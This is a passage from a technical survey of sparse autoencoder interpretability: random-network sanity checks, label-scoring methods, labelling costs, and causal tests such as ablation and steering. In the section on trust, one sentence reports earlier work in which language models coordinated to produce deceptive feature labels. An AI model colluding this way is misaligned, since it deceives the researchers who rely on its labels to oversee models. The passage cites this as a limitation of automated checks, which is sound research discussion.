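Even a reliable score that is free of shortcuts may not support the conclusion researchers draw from it. If a high score means that an SAE found something the model learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this prediction on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

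The researchers trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input, while others had random embeddings too. In a control version, each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, so nothing in the network could identify the token. They sampled 100 features per SAE and scored them mainly by fuzzing.

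In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that scores separated trained and random one-layer models well. It also fits the earlier test on Pythia-70m, in which features from a random network looked much worse.

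The features themselves were different, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total strength that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "man" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

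A random network can have features like "man" because the same word always enters it as the same list of numbers, and random weights don't erase the difference between words. The label "the word 'man'" is correct and should score highly, but the high score isn't evidence that the network learned the concept. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting results for random networks alongside the usual scores, and measuring how abstract the features are.

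Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
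- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine when a feature fires are random, and training can change only the threshold and the directions.

In a detection test on 200 features, a soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.87 (0.88 in the body of the paper) and a normal one averaged 0.90. The researchers also compared the SAEs on three other common measures. The table shows the results for the BatchTopK design.

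| SAE | Variance explained | Best single feature as a concept detector | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal-editing test measures whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others. For example, researchers copy some of the feature strengths for "Tokyo" onto "Paris". After the edit, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. An algorithm learns which features to copy, and the score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the rest. A good result could therefore come from many features acting together, even if no single feature has the role its label suggests.

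Korznikov and colleagues' summary says that the random versions match normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), concept detection (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but each figure is for the restricted version that scored best on that measure. The soft-frozen SAE did best at causal editing, while other frozen versions scored between 0.40 and 0.64. Across all their models and layers, the normal SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

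The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept that the model represents, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. More importantly, the encoder was free to learn, and the interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines.

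The frozen encoder is a better test of whether random firing patterns get lower scores, and to some extent they do. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while normal features averaged 0.90. That share is still surprisingly high. One likely reason is that similar texts produce similar activity in a trained model, so even a random direction can pick out related passages.

Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of normal training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Most of its directions had by then barely moved from their random starting points. They suspect that much of what looks like feature discovery is the efficient use of nearly random directions, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

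### Whether the scores or the features are at fault

These results could mean that high scores are too easy to get or that the features are poor. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not rejecting SAEs. The random networks support this reading, because their features differed from those of trained models but got similar scores, and a better measure could have distinguished them.

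The other experiment in the same paper, which didn't involve labels, makes it harder to blame only the scores. The researchers created artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then checked how many of the true directions it found. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%.

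The low figures are partly due to rare features, because the SAEs found almost only the most common directions. With the frequencies used, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE that recovered only either group would miss most of the directions but a much smaller share of the activations.

When every direction was equally common, so that rarity couldn't explain the results, BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 directions but explained about two thirds of the variance. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK's result is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activity well with the wrong features. However, the artificial data was more crowded than a real model, with one active direction for every five dimensions, compared with about one for every 14 in the SAEs for Gemma. TopK's advantage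 also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions again did nearly as well as the normal one.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The scores can't show that the model learned a feature, because they don't measure that. Some SAEs also learn the wrong features, at least in artificial data, and the usual scores might not reveal this. A high score is still useful evidence for the narrower claim that a label predicts where a feature fires. A low score is harder to interpret, because the problem could be the explainer, the scorer, the sample or the feature. Some low-scoring features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output, which intervention scoring is designed to test.

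### Scoring without written labels

Leaving out the label can narrow down the causes of a low score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* does this with intruder detection, in which people see five passages, four of which activate a feature, and pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

In the larger version of that experiment, with 105 features, human accuracy averaged 64%. It was above 80% for about a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The correlation for fuzzing was 0.69, but the comparison favours this task because the model and the people answered the same questions. The human participants were also the paper's two authors, who knew the subject well. Claude was usually slightly worse than they were at recognising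 features, so it was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see.

The researchers also tried a method that needs less compute because it uses a small embedding model. A feature scores well if the model places the passages that activate the feature closer to one another than to other text. An existing model did poorly until the researchers trained it for this task.

Both methods avoid penalizing a good feature for a bad label, but some of the other problems remain. In intruder detection, the intruder's marks are on random tokens, so a rater might spot it by its odd marks without understanding the pattern. Testing rules that ignore the text, as Chen does, could show how much this matters. A feature that fires only on "man" would also pass easily, even in a random network.

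Another approach starts from concepts that people have already annotated. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied it to SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. For each annotated attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird, they looked for a small group of features that together fire on the images with that attribute. They measured the match by F1 score and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE, because a large dictionary will contain some good matches by luck.

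They then test the match on pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute. If a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. This can expose a feature that actually responds to something that often appears with stripes, such as a particular background. Klotz and colleagues report that, of the measures they tested, only these two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. They recommend a moderate dictionary size because larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less accurately to the changed images.

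Their method requires a list of concepts in advance and gives no credit to features for anything not on the list. The line counters in Claude 3.5 Haiku would have failed this test unless someone had already thought to annotate each token's position in the line.

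## What it costs to label a whole dictionary

More reliable scores require more passages, stronger scorers or human raters, all of which cost money. The table gives the price of each step for an example model, Gemma 2 9B, from running the model to checking the labels by hand. It assumes one dictionary of 16,384 features at each of the model's 42 layers, or 688,128 features in all.

| Step | Per 100,000 features | Gemma example |
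|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | – | a few dollars |
| Writing labels | $20 | $138 |
| Testing: embedding | $50 | $344 |
| Testing: detection | $588 | $4,000 |
| Testing: fuzzing | $676 | $4,700 |
| Testing: simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $24,800 |
| Testing: simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $128,700 |
| Sorting by hand | $93,300 | $642,000 |

Paulo and colleagues estimated the prices for writing and testing labels, assuming 100 passages per feature for each test and Llama 70B as the scorer, except in the embedding test, which uses a much smaller model. The price of sorting by hand is calculated from the times and pay that Kim and colleagues report for DECODE. The top row is a rough calculation.

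### Collecting activations and writing labels

One run of the model gives the strength of every feature at every layer, so this step takes little compute. A model with nine billion parameters does about 18 billion arithmetic operations per token, and the encoders of 42 SAEs add about 5 billion. For 10 million tokens, a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would need about 40 minutes. Storage is more of a problem, because with up to 60 active features per token at each layer, the run could produce 25 billion non-zero strengths. Finding enough examples of rare features might take ten times as much text, which would raise the cost to tens of dollars and require ten times the storage.

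Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs $200 per million features, or $138 in the Gemma example. This may be too low, because the explainer reads 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, and that alone would cost about $300 at the price per token implied by their scoring estimates. Either way, writing labels is a small part of the total cost.

### Testing the labels

In the Gemma example, testing the explanations with both detection and fuzzing would cost about $8,700, or 98% of the total for writing and testing them. Testing costs more because the explainer needs only one prompt per feature, while the scorer judges 100 passages for each test and must process its instructions again with every few passages. About 70% of the input to a detection test is repeated text that a provider could store and reuse, so the actual cost could be lower.

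Simulation costs more because the scorer has to predict how strongly the feature activates on every token. A cheaper version of simulation gets all the predictions for a passage at once, but it needs the scorer's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not share. Without them, the scorer has to write out its predictions token by token.

A more expensive scorer doesn't necessarily help. Detection with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $37,800 in the Gemma example, but Claude's detection and fuzzing scores had a similar distribution to Llama's.

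In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The low figures seem to assume that each feature's label is tested on only five passages. EleutherAI's listed prices for Claude, per million features, were $3,400 for labels and $2,540 for a five-passage test, which gives about $8,900 for 1.5 million features. With 100 passages per feature, the total would be about $81,000. The listed price for simulation also covered only five passages, so the comparison between methods is still reasonable.

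By late 2026 the price of detection had fallen by another factor of ten. Chen calculates that Jev, the commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, can run a 100-passage detection test for $58 per 100,000 features, or about $400 in the Gemma example. In a trial on 50 GPT-2 features, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.80 with the real labels and 0.50 with shuffled ones, so it does use the label. But these prices are for Jev alone. Chen also tried two open models of the same kind on simulation, and neither clearly did better with real labels than with shuffled ones.

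### Checking by hand

The three DECODE experts made 473 judgements in 371 minutes, or about 0.8 minutes each, and earned $70 an hour. At that rate, judging every feature in one Gemma layer once would take 218 hours and cost $15,300. All 42 layers would take about 9,200 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person.

Even this understates the work of labelling by hand, because the experts only sorted features into categories after language models had written the labels and computed the scores. Many features also needed more than one judgement. The more careful labelling of the 233 reference features took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. At that speed, the Gemma example would take 23,600 hours and cost $1.65 million.

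Writing and testing a label would take even longer. If a person needed five seconds for each of the 100 passages in a detection test, the test alone would take over eight minutes, ten times as long as a sorting judgement. In EleutherAI's 2024 comparison of explainers, a person labelled 35 features, while each language model labelled 350.

Kim and colleagues avoided most of the cost of sorting by using their less accurate classifier for almost all of it. Paying three experts $70 an hour for three hours each comes to $630, about 4% of $15,300.

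Judging a random sample is a cheaper way to estimate how often the labels fail. Judging 384 features in a layer would take about five hours, cost about $360, and estimate the share of good labels to within about five percentage points. Doing this for all 42 layers would cost about $15,000, as much as judging every feature in one layer. But a sample can't identify which of the unchecked features have bad labels.

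Researchers can also choose more carefully which examples they show to raters. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) does this for neurons in two image models. Many images reveal little about whether a description fits, so the method shows raters the informative ones more often and corrects for this when it calculates the result. This made testing about 30 times cheaper than with randomly chosen images. Combining several raters' answers in a statistical model then cut the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five. The savings could differ for SAE features in text.

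### What a low price leaves out

Labelling and scoring every feature costs a few thousand dollars, but the scores may change when someone repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues' results for Pythia imply that a reliable detection score requires about 14 draws of 20 passages. That is 280 passages rather than the 100 assumed above, so detection in the Gemma example would cost about $11,300 with Llama or $1,100 with Jev. Scores for Apertus were less stable, and the same formula gives about 40 draws, which would cost $32,000 with Llama. Gemma's scores could be more or less stable than those of either model.

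Causal tests cost extra because each feature needs its own runs of the model, whereas a single run collects activations for all features. With 100 passages of 32 tokens per feature, the model would have to process 2.2 billion tokens, 220 times as many as for collecting activations. This would take about 110 hours on the same GPU, which is affordable.

Deciding what to measure and whether the result fits the label is harder. In Paulo and colleagues' proposed intervention scoring, the model continues each prompt once normally and once with the feature altered, and a scorer judges how much better the label fits the altered text. The researchers compare interventions of the same overall strength, because a strong enough one can force the model into a fixed output that is trivial to describe. A label written from activating examples may also need to be replaced with one about the feature's effects,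 which adds another round of writing and testing.

Lieberum and colleagues' main release for Gemma 2 has over 30 million features, and labelling them with detection and fuzzing would cost about $385,000 at the Llama prices. Making a single sorting judgement for each feature would take 400,000 hours. Researchers cannot simply carry the labels over to a retrained SAE, since many of its features will be different. They would also have to start again for a new language model or a different layer.

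### Labelling fewer features

Some features don't need a language model to label them. EleutherAI looked for features that were active mostly on 20 or fewer distinct tokens, then put those tokens into random strings of other tokens. If a feature still fires, the surrounding text doesn't matter much, and a list of its tokens can serve as the label. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the features in early layers behaved this way.

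Another option is to pay for labels only on features that reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a model that predicts protein structures. They measured each feature's stability as its average cosine similarity to its closest match in each of two other training runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did intruder detection on 141 features that fire fairly rarely. A feature passed if Claude found the intruder at least half the time (chance is 20%).

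| Features sent to Claude | Number judged | Number that passed | Judged per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 8.3 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
| At least half of activity on one amino acid | 25 | 14 | 1.8 |

The stability filter cut the number of features judged per pass by a factor of 4.4 (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.5). The cost per pass fell by a factor of 5.2, from $1.69 to $0.33, because Claude also wrote shorter answers about stable features. The researchers chose this group of features after an earlier comparison found no benefit from stability, so the result needs confirmation on new features.

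The filter also missed eight of the 17 features that passed. These included several of the most interesting ones, such as features for zinc-binding sites in proteins, which the researchers confirmed against a protein database. The saving also leaves out the cost of training two more SAEs. Judging all 141 features cost $28.76, probably less than the extra training. For the full dictionary of 2,048 features, Jedryszek and Crook estimate a cost of $420 without the filter and $43 with it, so the filter makes more sense for large dictionaries or where other training runs already exist.

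The filter in the bottom row found more features and needed only one SAE. It selects features that fire mostly on one amino acid, which was also the main pattern Claude seemed to recognise. A simple rule that compared the highlighted amino acids picked the intruder 36% of the time, against 34% for Claude. The filter may therefore be good at predicting Claude's answers without being good at finding useful features. Jedryszek and Crook devised it after seeing the results for the same features, so it too needs a fresh test.

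For many purposes, researchers only need labels for the features relevant to their question. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features specific to individual languages among the roughly two million in dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B. They ran the model on text in 15 languages and kept features that fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, but less than half as often in every other language. Labelling the 540 features that remained cost about $5, and testing the labels cost about $45. At the same price per feature, labelling and testing all two million would have cost over $190,000.

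This approach finds only features that meet the selection rule. A feature for a rare Japanese word would fail the 10% requirement, however specific to Japanese it was. The explainer's label can also differ from the reason the rule selected the feature. One feature that passed as specific to Japanese was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, and the explainer received only the strongest examples. Labelling on demand is better for answering a known question than for finding unexpected features.

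### Agents that test their own labels

A labelling agent is a language model that proposes a label, writes new text to test it, checks whether the feature fires on that text, and then revises the label. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent with four rounds of revision used 13 language model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature on a set of 26 features. This cost 34 times as much as writing one label without testing it.

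The agent is still cheap in absolute terms. With GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, it costs $0.006 per feature, or about $4,100 in the Gemma example. That is close to the price of a detection test with Llama, and the result includes a record of the alternatives the agent tried. With frontier models, it costs less than $0.13 per feature, or up to $89,000 for the whole example. The agent needs stored passages and live access to both the model and the SAE.

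Liu and colleagues' agent also tests how a feature affects the output. By default, it changes the feature's strength at the token where the feature fires most strongly, checks which words become more or less likely, and uses this to revise its description. It saves successful strategies for later features, which could reduce failed attempts.

A sensible compromise is to use agents only where cheaper methods give conflicting or poor results, which is roughly what EleutherAI proposed in 2024. Sending a tenth of the features in the Gemma example to an agent running on a frontier model would cost at most $9,000. However, a misleading label with a high score would never reach the agent.

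### Money or trust

For a set of dictionaries like the Gemma example, it is now harder to get labels that people can trust than to pay for them. Labels and a detection test cost about $540 with Jev and $4,200 with Llama, much less than paying people to sort a single layer.

Testing features more rigorously adds to the cost. The intruder test on proteins cost about $0.20 per feature, which would come to $140,000 for the Gemma example. Saving money on a test can also make it unreliable. Jedryszek and Crook checked theirs on 20 control detectors that each responded to one known amino acid. Claude found the intruder 17% of the time when its answers were limited to 16 tokens, and 97% of the time when it was allowed 512. Without those controls, the researchers could have concluded that the features were meaningless when the test itself was at fault.

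A team can't remove every doubt about its labels by spending more on automated tests, because the same kind of model often writes and judges the labels. Kim and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. People can provide an independent check if they agree on a standard. A team with $15,000 to spend on the Gemma example would probably gain more from having people judge a random sample this way than from another round of automated scores.

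## How to test whether a feature is causal

A feature can have an accurate label and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose a feature fires on all legal text and nothing else. It might be a by-product that one layer creates and no later layer uses. Or it might only correlate with something the model does use. Contracts are formal as well as legal, so a separate feature for formal writing could produce the model's formal tone. The "legal language" feature would then predict the tone without affecting it.

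To test whether a feature is causal, researchers have to change it while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Reading more activating examples can't show this, because the feature fires on the same text whether or not it affects the output.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Such an experiment can support three claims about a feature and a behaviour, such as writing in a legal style:

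- Necessity: removing the feature weakens or stops the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: adding the feature where it is absent produces the behaviour.
- Specificity: changing the feature changes this behaviour and little else.

Specificity here concerns a feature's effects, unlike the specificity of a label, which concerns the text on which the feature fires. A feature can be necessary, sufficient or specific without being the other two. If nearly all of a model's predictions depend on a feature, removing it will stop the legal writing along with everything else, so the feature is necessary but not specific. If the model has several ways to produce legal writing, one feature could be sufficient without being necessary.

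### Ablation, steering and swapping

The three basic interventions all edit the activation vector x along the feature's direction d_i. Here f_i is the feature's strength on the current token:

ablation: x' = x − f_i d_i

steering: x' = x + a d_i

swapping: x'_A = x_A + (f_i(B) − f_i(A)) d_i

The model then continues from x' instead of x. Ablation tests necessity by removing the feature's contribution. Steering tests sufficiency by adding an amount a that the researcher chooses. Swapping sets the feature's strength on input A to its strength on input B, so the strength is always one the feature really takes. It also leads to the precise prediction that the output should change in the way B differs from A.

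Setting a neuron to zero can be a poor way to delete it, because zero may be an unusual value for that neuron. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that SAE features mostly avoid this problem because they are usually zero.

Before SAEs became popular, researchers tested machine-written labels by swapping neuron values between prompts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL used its neurons in the way implied by the GPT-4 labels from OpenAI's 2023 work. For example, the researchers ran the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but gave a set of neurons the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carried the year, the model should answer 2001.

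For each concept, researchers ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's labels had scored, then swapped a growing share of them, starting from the top. On most tasks, the neurons with the best labels had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words in the test prompts had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect. Activity that tracks a concept can help researchers decide where to intervene, but it doesn't prove that the model uses that activity.

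The labels were also inaccurate about when the neurons fired. Among 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the average F1 score on new sentences was 0.56. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether accurate labels would have picked out causal neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as the label predicted, and concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong unit to study.

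### Why the reconstruction error has to go back in

If researchers edit the features and pass the new reconstruction to the model, they also delete the error e = x − x̂.

In the worked example with three features, the token had x = (2, 0.3), and the "legal language" feature gave x̂ = (1.8, 0). Deleting that feature from the reconstruction leaves (0, 0), while deleting it from x leaves (0.2, 0.3). The difference between these results is the reconstruction error, and the feature does not cause any change in the output that comes from losing that error. Losing the error can do a lot of damage, as Gao and colleagues found when they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions.

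The remedy is to add only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation:

x' = x + x̂(edited features) − x̂(original features)

One way to edit a feature's strength is to add the resulting change in the decoder's output to the model's activation. This leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the decoder's constant unchanged. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses this method on models that control robots, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses it on image models. If the edit multiplies one feature's strength f_i by α, it adds (α − 1) f_i d_i to the activation, where d_i is the feature's decoder direction. Setting α to 0 ablates the feature, and setting it to 1 leaves the activation unchanged.

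Some studies compare an edited reconstruction with an unedited one, so both lack the SAE's reconstruction error. This is fairer than comparing an edited reconstruction with the original activation, but it tests the feature in a model already degraded by the loss of that error.

Keeping the error also has a drawback, because part of the concept may remain in it. After the correct ablation above, 0.2 of the activation still points in the legal direction. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty are prone to this because the penalty pushes feature strengths down. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the effect on a toy model by keeping each token's active features and finding the strengths that best reconstructed the activation. These were on average 22.5% higher than the SAE's own, so ablation with such an SAE removes too little.

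### Duplicate features

Ablation can also miss a feature that the model does use. Imagine that a model has two features for legal language, A and B, which fire together and have directions at right angles. A later layer reads the larger of the two, and the result determines how strongly the model favours legal wording:

output = max(f_A, f_B)

| Text | Intervention | Strength of A | Strength of B | Output |
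|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contract | Delete A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Contract | Delete B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Contract | Delete both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | Add A at strength 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Deleting either feature alone leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a researcher who tests one feature at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. But deleting both removes the behaviour. Either feature is sufficient to produce it, as the recipe shows for A, so neither is necessary on its own.

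Mueller compares this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. Mueller therefore recommends both deleting a component where it is active and adding it where it is not.

Deleting every combination is impractical because a token with 100 active features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set by adding whichever component has the most effect at each step. This requires far fewer tests, but it would fail in this example because no single deletion has any effect, so nothing would direct the search to A or B first.

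Exact duplicates may be rare. Mueller notes that when several parts of a network promote the same output, their effects usually add up. If the output above were f_A + f_B, deleting either feature would reduce it from 6 to 3, and the test would detect both. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstration in a large language model of simultaneous causes that were each enough to produce the full effect alone.

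Backup components can make ablation, or deleting a component to measure its effect, misleading. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy a name to the end of a sentence. If researchers delete these heads, others that normally contribute little take over the copying. Ablation therefore finds the main heads but understates their importance, and it finds the backups only if the main heads have already been deleted.

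### Strength, sign and position

Steering can make a feature look more important than it is. Suppose a feature's strength never exceeds 5 in normal use, and a later layer responds only to activity above 8 in that direction. Steering by 10 will change the output, although the feature normally never does.

Researchers often steer features strongly because the effects are easy to see. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered features in Gemma 3 4B by twice their highest recorded strength, both positively and negatively, at every token. They chose these strengths so that a language model could judge the effects consistently. Experiments like this show what a feature's direction can do to a model. To find out what the feature normally does, researchers also need to test strengths within its usual range, at tokens where it usually fires.

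The sign of the cosine similarity between a feature and a concept also matters, but researchers often ignore it when matching the two. The first version of Bal's test always steered in the positive direction. When the matching feature pointed the opposite way, this pushed the output below zero, and a ReLU then set it to zero. The measured effect was therefore exactly zero, and the feature looked inert because of this error in the test.

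Another choice is where in the text to measure the effect. Most studies ablate a feature at the token where it fires most strongly, but that token can differ between SAEs. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, so that each numbered feature should mean roughly the same thing in all six. A feature's strongest token was the same in any two of them only 14% of the time.

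When Noël measured each of six SAEs at its own strongest tokens, disagreement between the SAEs about particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variance in ablation effects. Measuring all six at the same tokens reduced this to about zero. The choice of token within a feature accounted for 67% of the variance, so a single ablation result is weak evidence about a feature unless the researchers report which token they used, and measuring at several tokens is safer.

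### Matched controls

Almost any edit to a model's activations will change its output a little, so researchers need to know how much an arbitrary edit of the same kind would change it. They usually measure this by making the same edit to a random set of other features. These should fire about as often and as strongly as the features under test, since deleting features that rarely fire would have little effect.

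*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests 26 features by repeating the experiment on three control sets of 26 random features, matched on frequency and average strength, with the same prompts and random seeds. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the size of the edit directly by adding random features to the control set until the total vector removed is about as long as the original one.

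A random direction in the activation space is a worse control than the direction of another feature. It will be almost at right angles to the model's usual activity, so it could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) therefore includes a control that replaces only the direction, using 20 other live features from the same dictionary:

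x' = x + a ‖f_i d_i‖ × d_j / ‖d_j‖

This edit is the same size as the original and applies to the same tokens, but it points along feature j instead of feature i.

Adjusting for the size of the change to the activation can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's features with features from a partly random dictionary that fired equally often. The trained features had about 0.7 times the effect of the random ones, but about 1.7 times the effect per unit of change to the activation. Noël recommends reporting the adjusted figure, which measures how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction, but the raw figure is still needed to show how much the feature contributes at its normal strength.

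A large effect may also just mean that the edit broke the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked a model true-or-false questions and counted a changed answer as evidence only if it was still "True" or "False".

### Formal languages

Nobody has a full list of what a large language model needs to track. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided this problem by training small two-layer models on artificial languages whose rules they had written. One consisted of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before the one, two or three expressions it applies to. To finish a sequence correctly, a model has to track how many expressions are still missing.

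The researchers trained SAEs on the output of the first layer and found a feature that fired when exactly one more expression was needed. They then gave the model unfinished sequences and set the feature's strength to zero, its highest observed value, or the negative of that value. If the model used the feature as a counter, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. The four sequences they report needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote that many every time.

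The result was similar in a simple version of English. One feature fired only on adjectives, but changing its strength had almost no effect on the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech the model wrote, or on how often its sentences were grammatical.

Several of the usual explanations for finding no effect don't apply here. The researchers tried both signs and kept the size of their changes within the feature's normal range. They did run the model on reconstructions without adding the error back, but that would be more of a concern if they had found an effect. Duplicate features like those in the example above can't explain the result either, because raising one of them is enough to change the output. The model might instead rely on several features that have to agree, or recalculate the count in its second layer from the earlier tokens. The experiment can't rule out either possibility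 because it changed only one feature at a time.

Menon and colleagues then added a term to the training loss to encourage features with predictable effects. Let g(f) be the logits that the rest of the model computes from the feature strengths f of one token, and let f* be the strengths for the most similar token in the same sequence. For a random λ between 0 and 1, the extra term is the squared difference between

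g(λf + (1 − λ)f*) and λg(f) + (1 − λ)g(f*)

The term is small when mixing the features of two tokens mixes the model's outputs in the same proportions. With this change, the SAE learned an adjective feature that did affect the model's output. Raising it correctly made nouns more likely, since only nouns can follow adjectives in this language. The model was therefore sensitive to some direction related to adjectives at that layer, which the ordinary SAE's feature had not captured.

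However, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mix of words changed much, so the effect wasn't very specific. The new term also favours features with a simple, nearly linear effect on the output. It produced working features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which always allow the same next words, but not for nouns, where the allowed next words depend on the rest of the sentence. It produced none in the arithmetic language. Menon and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

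### A toy model with known concepts

Bal used an even simpler model, in which the true directions are known exactly. The model is trained to compress 32 input variables, which stand for concepts, into eight numbers and then recover them. After training, it represented 22 of the concepts well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the eight numbers, each with 128 features: a good one with four features active at a time and a poor one with 13.

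For each concept, Bal found the feature with the most similar direction and counted it as a match if the cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, was at least 0.90. Bal then switched on one concept at a time, ablated its matching feature and calculated:

specificity = drop in the concept's output / average change in the other outputs

A value near 1 means that the ablation affected everything about equally.

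| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matches that never fired for their concept | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median specificity (95% confidence interval) | 134 (107–167) | 68 (22–106) |

Most matches were causal and highly specific, even in the poor SAE. The exceptions had cosine similarities between 0.986 and 0.9998, but they never fired when their concept was present, so ablating them did nothing. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of up to 77% for the poor SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run and covers the closest feature for all 22 concepts, including many whose similarity was below 0.90.

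All five exceptions have the same cause. The toy model stored some concepts in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, such as concepts 1 and 8. In the good SAE, one feature was the closest match for both. It fired every time concept 1 was present, with a specificity of 535, and never fired for concept 8, because a feature's strength can't be negative.

This is mainly a problem with the matching rule. A rule that accounted for sign would have rejected all five, since the feature's direction is almost exactly opposite to concept 8's. Bal kept only the closest match for each concept, so the SAE may contain another feature that does fire for concept 8. The result is a good reason not to treat geometric similarity as proof that an SAE has found a concept, but it doesn't show that the SAE learned features that the model doesn't use.

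Steering gave a different result from ablation. When Bal pushed the activation in that feature's negative direction, the output for concept 8 rose with a specificity of 310. A feature's direction can therefore be useful for controlling a concept even if the feature is useless for detecting it. But the feature's own strength is never negative, so this result applies to the direction rather than to how the feature normally works. The exact rates also come from one training run per SAE, and Bal tested each concept alone.

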